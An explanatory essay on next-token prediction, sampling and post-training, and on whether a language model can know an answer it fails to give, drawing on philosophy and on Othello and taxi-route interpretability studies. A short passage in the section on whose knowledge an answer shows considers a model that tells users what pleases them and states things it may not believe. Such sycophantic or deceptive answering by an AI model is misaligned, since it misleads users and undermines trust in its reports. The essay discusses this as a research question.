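# Next-token prediction and whether a language model can know an answer it fails to give

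## How does a language model produce an answer?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They get most plain factual questions right, but they sometimes give a wrong answer, then the right one when the user asks again, rewords the question or objects. People who see this often ask whether the model knew the right answer all along. That depends on what "know" means for such a system and on what experiments find inside it. Both are hard to discuss without some understanding of how a model produces an answer.

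### From text to probabilities

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words take one token each, while words in other languages are split into more tokens. For example, the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of tokens.

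The context is all the text the model conditions on, including the developer's instructions (which users rarely see), any earlier turns of the conversation, the user's question, and whatever part of the answer the model has already written. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) distinguishes the bare model, which only continues text, from the assistant that engineers build around it. In Shanahan's example, a program places a hidden introduction before the user's question. The introduction announces a conversation with a "clever and knowledgeable AI agent" and shows two sample exchanges, so that a reply becomes the most likely continuation. Today's assistants depend less on such introductions because their developers train them on conversations, but a program still joins everything into one long string for the model to continue.

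The network first replaces each token with a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer updates each token's list with information from the tokens before it. The lists that the layers compute are the model's hidden states. The network computes new hidden states for each context, but it always uses the same parameters, which are the numbers set during training. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters.

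At the last token of the context, the final hidden state has to become a set of probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out this step. The hidden state is a vector *h* of a few thousand numbers, and every token *v* in the vocabulary has a vector *u*(*v*) of the same length. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token a score, *z*(*v*). The model then converts scores into probabilities:

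*p*(*v*) = exp(*z*(*v*)) / Σ exp(*z*(*w*)), where the sum runs over all tokens *w* in the vocabulary.

The result is the next-token distribution: one probability for every token in the vocabulary, all of them adding up to 1.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Washington state. The correct answer is Olympia, though Seattle is much larger and better known. The model gives Seattle a probability of 0.55, Olympia 0.35, and all other answers together 0.10. These numbers are invented, and each answer is treated as one token for simplicity. Seattle's score is higher than Olympia's by the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.35, or about 0.45. The network has computed a substantial probability for the correct answer, even though it ranks Seattle higher.

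### What training adjusts

Those probabilities come in the first place from pretraining, in which developers run the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the web. At every position the model computes its next-token distribution, and the training program looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty at that position is −log *p*. It is zero if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains the penalty as a measure of surprise. Training aims to minimise its average:

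loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(actual token at position *t* | all tokens before *t*), summed over the *N* positions in the text.

After each batch of text, the program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If a passage names Olympia as the capital and the model gave that token a probability of 0.35, the loss for that token is 1.05 (in natural logarithms). If the probability had been 0.90, the loss would have been 0.11.

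A model's average penalty is lowest when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the training text. Suppose a context appears 100 times, followed by Olympia 70 times and by Seattle 30 times. A model that predicts 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61. One that predicts 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher average penalty, 0.76, even though it gives more probability to the correct answer, Olympia. Aboulalaâ concludes that high probability means "typical, not correct". Whether a model can still come to know things through such training is a separate question.

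Real contexts seldom repeat word for word, so a table counting which tokens followed each context would be of little use. A network can still predict the next token because contexts with similar continuations end up with similar hidden states. Adjustments made for one context during training therefore carry over to similar ones, including contexts that never occurred in the training text.

### From probabilities to an answer

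The distribution covers one token. To write a whole answer, the system picks a token, appends it to the context and runs the network again, and it repeats this until the model produces a special token that marks the end. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the loop with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token. With "all" in place, it gives "the" 0.77. The probability of the two-token continuation is the product, 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The general form of this is the chain rule:

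*P*(answer | question) = *p*(token 1 | question) × *p*(token 2 | question, token 1) × … × *p*(last token | everything before it).

Any long answer has a tiny probability, even a good one, because each additional token multiplies the probability by another number below 1. The same answer can also be worded in many ways, so the chance that a model names Olympia is the sum of the probabilities of every reply that does so, from the bare name to a full paragraph.

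The loop also makes early tokens matter more than later ones. In pretraining, the model always continues from the real text, even where its own prediction was wrong, but when it answers a question, it continues from its own words. Once it has written "Seattle", every later token depends on that word.

Greedy decoding, one way to pick the token, always takes the most probable one. In the example it always gives Seattle, so the output never shows that Olympia had a probability of 0.35. It would also always give Seattle if the probabilities were 0.46 for Seattle and 0.44 for Olympia. Jurafsky and Martin point out in *Large Language Models*, an earlier 2026 draft of a chapter of their textbook, that with greedy decoding the same model given the same context always generates the same string. They add that developers rarely use it for open conversation because its text is generic and repetitive.

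The usual alternative is sampling, which draws the next token at random according to the distribution. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. Seattle's piece takes up 55% of the line and Olympia's 35%, so about 35 of every 100 throws land on Olympia. The network determines only the lengths of the pieces, since the throw is random and uses no information about language. If one run gives Seattle and the next gives Olympia, the network may have computed exactly the same thing both times.

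Developers can change the distribution before the system draws a token by using a setting called temperature (*T*). The system divides every score by *T* before converting scores into probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to total 1. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 0.5 the power is 2, so the three probabilities become their squares: 0.3025, 0.1225 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.435, gives about 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02.

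| Setting | Seattle | Olympia | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

Temperature never changes the order. No setting puts Olympia ahead of Seattle, and a low one makes the correct answer rarer, because it strengthens whichever answer already leads. (The table treats "all others" as a single token. If ten tokens shared that 0.10 equally, they would together reach 0.43 at temperature 2, which is why high temperatures produce strange text.)

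Even at temperature 1, the probabilities of the many improbable tokens add up. Aboulalaâ supposes that these tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. The model is then almost certain to produce at least one of them over 500 tokens, and the rest of the text has to continue from it. Most deployed systems therefore remove the improbable tokens before drawing. A common rule keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches some threshold, such as 0.90. In the example, that leaves only Seattle and Olympia, now with probabilities of 0.61 and 0.39.

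### Post-training and thinking

A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It responded with another instruction, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which is a plausible continuation of the text. Developers now follow pretraining with post-training, which uses examples and rewards to turn the model into an assistant. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes their post-training as "substantial".

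Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model trains on many thousands of instructions paired with good responses. The penalty is still −log *p*, counted only on the tokens of the response. Preference training comes next. A person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more probable and the other less probable. The preferred response isn't necessarily true. Jurafsky and Martin give an example, adapted from a public dataset, in which the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. One response falsely states that Americans call all bottled processed foods smoothies, but it was preferred because the other response was only "Yes."

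The newest stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The model attempts each task several times, a program checks the results, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. The reward therefore depends on being right, at least where a program can tell. *Lecture 1* of Nathan Lambert's course on post-training, in the RLHF Book, says that, roughly, pretraining builds the model's knowledge of the world, instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format, and training on checkable tasks improves performance on such tasks.

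Reinforcement learning also tends to make responses longer. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a transformer, the standard network design for language models, trained from scratch to work out whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The researchers started with next-token prediction, then continued some runs with reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final token. Those runs did better than next-token prediction alone, and their responses grew longer as the reinforcement learning went on.

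In current assistants, most of the extra length is thinking, which is text that a model writes to work on a question before giving its final answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reinforcement learning trains the company's reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, to try different strategies and to recognise mistakes. The model produces thinking one token at a time, like any other text, and the thinking then becomes part of the context for the answer.

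That can change the probabilities a lot. Suppose the model first writes that Seattle is the state's largest city but that the legislature meets in Olympia. Olympia might then have a probability of 0.95 when the answer begins. In another draw, the model might write only about how well known Seattle is, leaving Olympia at 0.30. If 60% of draws go the first way and 40% the second, the overall probability of Olympia is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30, or 0.69. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented. When a model thinks first, the probability of an answer is an average over the many lines of thinking it could write beforehand.

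A model's layers compute a great deal in hidden states before each token, so not all of its work appears in its written thinking. Shortly before GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the news site The Information reported that the model passes its hidden states through the same layers more than once. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model design, considers it highly likely. Looping adds computation before each token, as extra layers would, and Raschka thinks a model that loops more may need to write out fewer steps. Astra still writes a chain of thought and produces its answer token by token.

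### What changes during a conversation

Developers fix a model's parameters when training ends, and nothing a user writes changes them. Jurafsky and Martin note that a prompt changes only the context and the values the network computes from it, and that the model loses whatever it picked up during a conversation when the conversation ends. If an assistant uses a search engine during the conversation, the results are added to the context. A developer may later train a new version of the model, perhaps on text that includes old conversations.

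So when the same model answers the same question twice, the answers can differ only because of chance or a changed context. If a user opens a new conversation and asks for the capital of Washington in the same words, the model samples from the same distribution, in which Olympia has a probability of 0.35. If the user instead replies "Are you sure?", the model samples from a different distribution, because the context now contains the question, the answer "Seattle" and an expression of doubt. The probability of Olympia may then be higher or lower than 0.35.

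## Does training on text prediction rule out knowledge?

When a language model answers correctly, users naturally say it knew the answer, which Shanahan argued in 2022 is only a loose way of speaking. In the paper's example, Alice asks which country lies south of Rwanda. Her friend Bob and BOT, a simple question-answering program built around a language model, both answer "Burundi", and Alice can fairly remark that both knew. But the model inside BOT has only computed which words are likely to follow the question, and Shanahan thinks it is a "profound category mistake" to equate that with knowing where Burundi is. The same model can predict that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", where there is no fact to know.

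Bob can also check what he believes by looking at a map, asking someone better informed or arguing the point, and he can then change his mind. The bare model has nothing outside its text to test a sentence against. Shanahan allows that it "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but nobody thinks an encyclopedia literally knows the facts it contains.

This objection weakens as engineers build more around the model. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, arranges possible systems in a hierarchy, from the bare model at the bottom to the simple chatbot, then systems that take in images, systems that can retrieve web pages or run code, and finally systems with a real or virtual body. At each step the word "belief" needs fewer caveats. A robot, for example, might be able to walk over to a pot and check whether it is full, which a simple chatbot cannot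 do. Shanahan is concerned with when such words are appropriate, and rejects a common reading of the earlier paper, that chatbots are "just" next-token predictors and so cannot have beliefs. Many current assistants are well up the hierarchy because they can search the web and run programs, but when one of them names a capital without looking it up, it is working much like the simple chatbot.

Bender and Koller (2020) had already made the stronger claim, in *Climbing towards NLU*, that a system that learns only from form cannot learn meaning, however much text it is trained on. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. That intent is usually about something outside language.

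Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It knows no English but is very good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how the person on one island, B, will reply to the person on the other, A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can get by with stock praise because A reads meaning into the reply. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer, because it has never connected the word "stick" with any object.

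Bender and Koller limit the claim to training on form alone. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from programs paired with the results of running them. Developers now train many models on images as well as text, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives a model feedback on whether its programs work. By Bender and Koller's standard, such models, unlike the octopus, do not learn from form alone. The argument still applies to whatever a model learns from text alone, which probably includes most facts about state capitals.

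### What the objective leaves open

Both arguments start from what the model was trained to do. The main reply is that a training objective determines which outputs earn a reward, but not how the network computes them. In pretraining, copying remembered passages would keep the penalty low on text the model has seen before. On new text, the model has to work out what is likely to come next, and one way to do that is to keep track of what the text describes. If small adjustments to the parameters can produce such a mechanism, and it lowers the penalty, training will tend to build it.

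Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the example of a physics textbook, whose next words are easier to predict with some grasp of physics. They also compare training to natural selection, which favours whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce. It gave toads perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, because toads with those states caught more flies.

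Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that "predicting the next token" covers many different tasks, including arithmetic (continuing "2 + 2 =") and logic (completing a syllogism about Socrates). They also question why explaining a model's output by token prediction, or by the underlying matrix multiplications, should compete with explaining it by knowledge. People accept that a human action has both a neurological and a psychological explanation. Anyone who thinks the lower-level explanation rules out the higher-level one for models has to explain why it doesn't for people. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, likewise attribute the argument that such a simple training objective rules out knowledge to misconceptions about optimisation.

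All this shows only that a text predictor could contain more than word statistics. Researchers have to examine a model's internals to find out whether it does.

### Othello-GPT and the taxi model

The best-known early test used Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It never received the rules, a picture of the board or any hint that the tokens stood for squares.

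After training on 20 million random legal games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was only 0.02%.

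The researchers then looked for the board in the network's hidden states. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to read from those states whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer the probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same method on an untrained network. Simpler, linear probes had error rates above 20%. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, explained why the linear probes did badly. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes can read that easily.

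Even an accurate probe may pick up information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the hidden states until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white, and let the network finish its computation. If the network relied on its record of the board, its predictions should now fit the altered board. The researchers counted each legal move it missed and each illegal move it included as an error. Judged against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. So the network had built a record of the board and used it to predict moves.

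Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later found that seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, also learn the board layout when trained on the game. Still, Othello is an easy case in one respect, because a list of moves determines the whole board and a network can work it out from them. But a model can learn which city is the capital of Washington only from what people have written about it, because nothing in the wording of a text determines the answer.

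Other researchers doubted that these internal records were coherent. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. If two sequences of moves lead to the same board, a model that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after both. Othello-GPT passed this test when trained on random games but failed for most pairs of openings when trained on championship games, although older tests had shown little difference between the two versions.

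Vafa and colleagues also trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The best model, trained on random routes, nearly always predicted a legal turn, and a probe could read the taxi's current position with 99% accuracy. But for half of the locations tested, the model failed to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent. The map the researchers drew from its routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the real street map.

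Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same model and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from its hidden states with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the hidden states to change the taxi's location, the model usually chose the correct turn for the new location. Most of its mistakes came from losing track of where the taxi was. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and on long, unusual journeys the signal for the true location weakened and could become weaker than the signal for a wrong one. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of journeys without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. In about 6% of the illegal moves, the model had given illegal moves a combined probability of less than 0.001, but random sampling picked one anyway.

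For this model, a wrong turn was poor evidence that the street was missing from its map. The result doesn't extend to every text predictor, because whether prediction produces an accurate internal record depends heavily on the training data. Beckmann and colleagues examined some of the models that Vafa and colleagues trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes. These had much worse maps, with only 13% to 17% of intersections identifiable to the same standard.

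### Where the philosophical debate stands

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude from experiments like these that language models represent the world. They reach this conclusion by considering five conditions that philosophers have proposed for mental representation, such as carrying information about the world and causing behaviour. They are less sure that models have beliefs, which on most theories also require stable dispositions to act. If a model behaves very differently after a small change in wording, it is hard to interpret it as having a settled view of anything. They call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

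In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend the view that a model transmits information as a library or a printing press does, and that even its new sentences get their meaning from the people who wrote its training text. They then raise a problem for this view, which is that models sometimes invent a new name for a new thing, and this is easier to explain if they have beliefs and intentions of a limited kind. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of AI cognition. They argue that models have a broad range of mental states, but stay neutral on consciousness. Grzankowski and colleagues more modestly hold that everyday practice gives some reason, which further evidence could defeat, to credit models with knowledge and beliefs, but that consciousness needs much more caution.

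*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes some sceptics who prefer a separate term, "instrumental knowledge", for what AI systems have, and others who hold that models "don't know anything" in the human sense. Human thinking develops through a body and shared practices, and text contains only traces of those. Othello-GPT does not refute this view, because a sceptic can accept that the network tracks a board and still deny that tracking amounts to knowing. Much of the disagreement is about what "knowing" requires, and both sides can accept that a model's parameters hold information that its answers sometimes fail to reflect.

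Grzankowski and colleagues describe such failures using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on a given occasion. Models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry", largely because they receive the word as a few tokens and not as separate letters, so the mistake is little evidence about whether they can count. But almost any mistake could be excused this way unless there is separate evidence that the ability exists. For the taxi model, that evidence came from its hidden states.

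### When the likeliest answer is false

The taxi model was trained on random walks, so its routes wander, often passing the destination and looping back. Beckmann and colleagues found that they could move it from extreme wandering to taking the shortest path by adjusting a single direction in its hidden states. The model could find a direct route but normally didn't, because direct routes were not typical of its training data.

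The same thing can happen with facts. Suppose a careless travel post breaks off just before naming the capital of Washington state. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that 60% of the people who write such posts believe the capital is Seattle and 40% know it is Olympia. Pretraining rewards probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs, so it pushes a model to give Seattle a probability of 0.60 here, even if the model has stored the right answer and uses it to continue more careful texts.

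So the same probabilities from the running example, 0.55 for Seattle and 0.35 for Olympia, could come from very different models. One model might have a firm record that Olympia is the capital and an estimate that people who write like this usually get it wrong. Another might have only a vague association between the state and both cities. A third might have learned what careful and careless writers each say, with nothing inside it that marks either answer as true, which is roughly what Shanahan's argument would suggest.

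In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built a test of this kind of error, *TruthfulQA*. It has 817 questions, such as what happens to someone who breaks a mirror, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, even though they did better on ordinary trivia questions with similar wording. One would expect this if better predictors are also better at reproducing popular errors. The gap between GPT-3 and people is partly due to the researchers dropping many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly.

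### Whose knowledge does an answer show?

A model that continues text has to continue it in someone's voice. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed describing a chatbot as playing a character. Shanahan added in his 2024 note that this makes everyday psychological words safer to use, because they then describe the character. If a user asks a model to write as a child who is failing geography, and the child names Seattle as the capital of Washington, that answer doesn't show that the model has no record of Olympia. Without such an instruction the character is less definite, but the context still affects what kind of speaker the model imitates. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3 did best when the text before the question encouraged truthful answers.

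So an answer may reflect what the model has stored, what the character would know, or what the character would choose to say. Goldstein and Levinstein consider two ways to interpret a model whose statements change from one conversation to the next. Each conversation could be a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, could lie behind all of them, in which case the model's statements can differ from what it believes. If a model says Seattle today and Olympia tomorrow, then two agents disagree under the first interpretation, while under the second a single agent has said at least one thing it may not have believed. Philosophers are still working on how to count such agents, as in *Where is the Mind?: Persona Vectors and LLM Individuation* (2026).

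Post-training makes one character, a knowledgeable and helpful assistant, the default, which removes much of the reason to imitate a careless travel writer. But the assistant gives the kind of answers its trainers rewarded, and people don't always reward the truth. Shanahan describes a model trained on human preferences as still predicting text, but favouring words that users and raters would approve of. In the paper's example, a raw model might continue a sentence about a divisive politician with either high praise or an insult. If raters are told to favour neutral answers, the trained model will write something like "a well-known politician", without necessarily having learned anything about the politician.

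Claims about consciousness are a clearer case. According to *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), developers have trained some commercial models to deny firmly that they are conscious, while others will discuss the possibility. This difference reflects what the developers wanted the assistant to say, so it isn't evidence of what the models have found out about themselves. Ben Levinstein raises a similar worry about factual answers in Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, asking whether ChatGPT gave an answer because it "thought it was true" or because the user seemed to want it.

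Post-training has mostly helped with plain facts. In 2022 OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, an early post-trained version of GPT-3, gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3 itself. In 2023 it reported that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on the same test before post-training, and much better afterwards. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, so it probably did not teach these models most of the facts. More likely, it changed which stored information they gave as answers. Newer models' scores are harder to interpret in this way, because TruthfulQA's questions have been public since 2021 and may be in their training text.

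## What would it mean to know an answer and fail to give it?

People also fail to give answers they know. A student might go blank in an exam and remember the date on the way home. We would naturally say the student knew it all along, but the evidence for that has to come from something other than the blank answer. Philosophers and psychologists have studied several such cases, and the evidence differs in each.

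### An examinee who feels like guessing

In "Knowledge, by Examples" (1966), the philosopher Colin Radford described Jean, a French-Canadian who sincerely says he knows no English history. When a friend quizzes him, Jean gets a good number of answers right, including 1603 as the year Queen Elizabeth I died, though he feels that he is guessing. He then vaguely recalls having studied some English history at school, as he in fact had. As Moon presents Radford's argument in *Knowledge and Belief*, so many right answers can't be a fluke, so Jean must have learned the dates and not forgotten them. He therefore remembers them, and so knows them. But he doesn't believe that Elizabeth died in 1603, so it seems possible to know something without believing it.

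David Armstrong replied in 1969 that the case is not clear enough to test a theory, and that philosophers should build an account of knowledge and belief on clearer examples and then see what it implies about Jean. Radford answered in 1988 that perhaps the case is clear, and that philosophers resist it because they learned to define knowledge as justified true belief without thinking of cases like this one.

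Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, gave students a similar story. Kate has memorised the date, but she panics when the teacher announces that one minute is left. Her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603" as a guess. Of 30 students asked whether Kate knew the date, 87% said yes, but only 37% of another 30 said yes when asked whether she believed it.

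Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, reply that "believe" has two senses. It can mean consciously endorsing a thought, which Kate doesn't do, or having information available to the mind, as people do with 7 + 5 = 12 even when asleep. They argue that Kate believes the date in the second sense and that her panic only masks the belief, just as packing can keep a fragile glass from shattering when struck. They repeated the survey with an extra question about a sleeping student, which drew attention to this sense. This time, 72% of those who said Kate knew the date also said she believed it.

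Jean and Kate both give the right answer, which is much of the reason for saying that they know it. If Kate had written "1613", the case for saying she knew the date would rest on evidence that she had stored it and that panic had blocked it. The story includes some such evidence, since she had recited the date to a friend a few hours earlier. A model that answers "Seattle" is like Kate writing "1613", so evidence that it knows the right answer has to come from elsewhere.

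### Abilities that fail on one occasion

Gilbert Ryle's account of knowledge allows for such failures. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle treats "know" as a word for a capacity to get things right and "believe" as a word for a tendency. A person can have a capacity without succeeding every time, and can show it in different ways. *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012), a blog essay, quotes Ryle's remark that the exercises of such dispositions can be "indefinitely heterogeneous". Someone who knows that Olympia is the capital of Washington can name it, correct a friend who says Seattle, and drive to the right city to see the state legislature. Success at most of these is good evidence of knowledge, even if the person once gives the wrong name.

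A model can also have the capacity to answer correctly but tend to answer incorrectly. A model that gives Seattle a probability of 0.55 and Olympia 0.35 as the capital of Washington State tends to say Seattle. Whether it has the capacity to get the capital right depends on how it answers other questions about the same fact.

J. L. Austin gave the best-known example of a failed ability in the lecture "Ifs and Cans" (1956), collected in *Philosophical Papers* (1961). A golfer misses a very short putt and is annoyed, because the golfer could have holed it. The claim is that the golfer could have holed it in exactly those conditions, and Austin thought that further putts might confirm this. It doesn't mean that the golfer would have holed it by trying, because the golfer did try, or that the ball would have gone in under better conditions. Human abilities sometimes fail, perhaps for no reason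 at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Langshaw Austin* describe a distinction that runs through Austin's work, between a general ability, an opportunity to use it and a particular exercise of it. The golfer had the ability and the opportunity but failed in this particular exercise of the ability.

Sampling can produce a miss of this kind. If a model gives Olympia a probability of 0.95 but sampling picks Seattle, the comparison with the golfer is fair. If the probability is 0.35, the comparison is much weaker, because people wouldn't normally say that a golfer who makes about a third of such putts has mastered them.

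Chomsky drew the distinction between competence and performance for speakers of a language in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Speakers' failures often have a known cause, such as limited memory or distraction. Few people can follow "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt" when they first hear it. With pencil and paper, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat killed the rat and the rat ate the malt. It is reasonable to credit them with knowing the grammar, because they handle countless simpler sentences by the same rules and because writing this one down removes the load on memory that explains the failure.

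This reasoning is harder to apply to single facts, because grammatical rules cover an unlimited number of sentences, while the capital of Washington is one item. A model that gets the other 49 state capitals right has shown that it understands the question, but this is very little evidence about whether it has stored Olympia, because nobody can work out one state's capital from the others.

Psychologists have found more direct evidence with single words. In 1966 Roger Brown and David McNeill read students the definitions of rare words and asked for the words. Sometimes a student felt certain of knowing a word but couldn't produce it, which is called the tip-of-the-tongue state. Students trying to recall "sextant", a navigational instrument, came up with "secant", "sextet" and "sexton". Students in this state guessed the word's first letter before hearing the answer, and they were right more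 than half the time. Someone who had never learned the word couldn't do that. The 0.35 that the model gives Olympia might be the same kind of partial information, if a model that had never learned the capital would give Olympia much less.

In all these cases the person tries to give the right answer but fails. This differs from a model withholding an answer because its instructions or training favour doing so.

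### Five accounts of knowledge, applied to models

These examples give reasons for saying that someone knew, but they don't define knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), the traditional analysis is that a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The last condition rules out lucky guesses, such as a confident and correct call of a coin toss. Gettier (1963) showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that the three conditions are not enough. The encyclopedia gives an example from the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara, in which travellers mistake a mirage for water and, when they reach the spot, happen to find water under a rock. Their belief that there was water at that spot was true and justified, but they didn't know it.

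People often use "know" less strictly in everyday speech. A teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may only want to count the students who answer "Vienna". Some philosophers accept this as a separate, weaker sense of "know" that requires only true belief.

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, translated five accounts of knowledge into requirements for language models.

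True belief, as defined in a version taken from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, requires more than a correct answer. The model must have high confidence in the true statement compared with the alternatives, and high confidence in whatever follows from that statement. It must not have high confidence in anything that contradicts it. A model that names Olympia as the capital of Washington but also states that the governor works in the state capital, Seattle, would not meet this definition.

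Justified true belief doesn't require complete consistency, but it does require a justification that researchers can inspect. The justification could be training text that states the fact, or a chain of reasoning whose steps are correct. A right answer alone doesn't show that a model had good grounds for it. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave two OpenAI models explanations that contained the right answer but reached it by guesswork or a vague memory. On science questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 67% to 85%, and GPT-4o's from 73% to 88%. Scoring only the answers would not have revealed that these gains came from poor justifications.

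A third account, from Linda Zagzebski, defines knowledge as belief that arises from intellectual virtue, roughly meaning that a person reaches the truth by aiming at it. Fierro and colleagues require that only truthfulness cause the model's belief. On this view, a model that says "Olympia" merely because the word often appears near "Washington" doesn't know the state's capital. They say that how to test for this is an open question, but suggest looking inside the model for a difference between recalling a fact and guessing it.

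Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as basic, meaning that it can't be broken down into belief plus other ingredients. Fierro and colleagues loosely translate this into the requirement that a fact be in the model's "knowledge bank", a store from which known statements can be extracted. They knew of nobody who had identified such a component in a language model. On the most extreme reading of this requirement, a model knows whatever it outputs, but Williamson still holds that knowing something entails believing it, as Rose and Schaffer point out.

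The remaining account, drawn from Austin's writing on knowledge, counts a true belief as knowledge if it usually leads to correct predictions about relevant matters. It resembles the strict version of true belief, but it allows occasional contradictions and excludes consequences irrelevant to the purpose at hand.

Fierro and colleagues tried several of these standards on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers together imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so the model didn't know the statement by the strict true-belief standard. It did know it by the predictive standard, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right about nearly all mammals. It also met the justified-belief standard, because when asked for a step-by-step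 explanation, it gave correct reasons and noted that platypuses are unusual. The strict standard may be too demanding for people as well, since many would give the same four answers.

The researchers also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, to rate a short statement of each account from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, ratings of 4 or 5 count as agreement and ratings of 1 or 2 as disagreement.

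| Account | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

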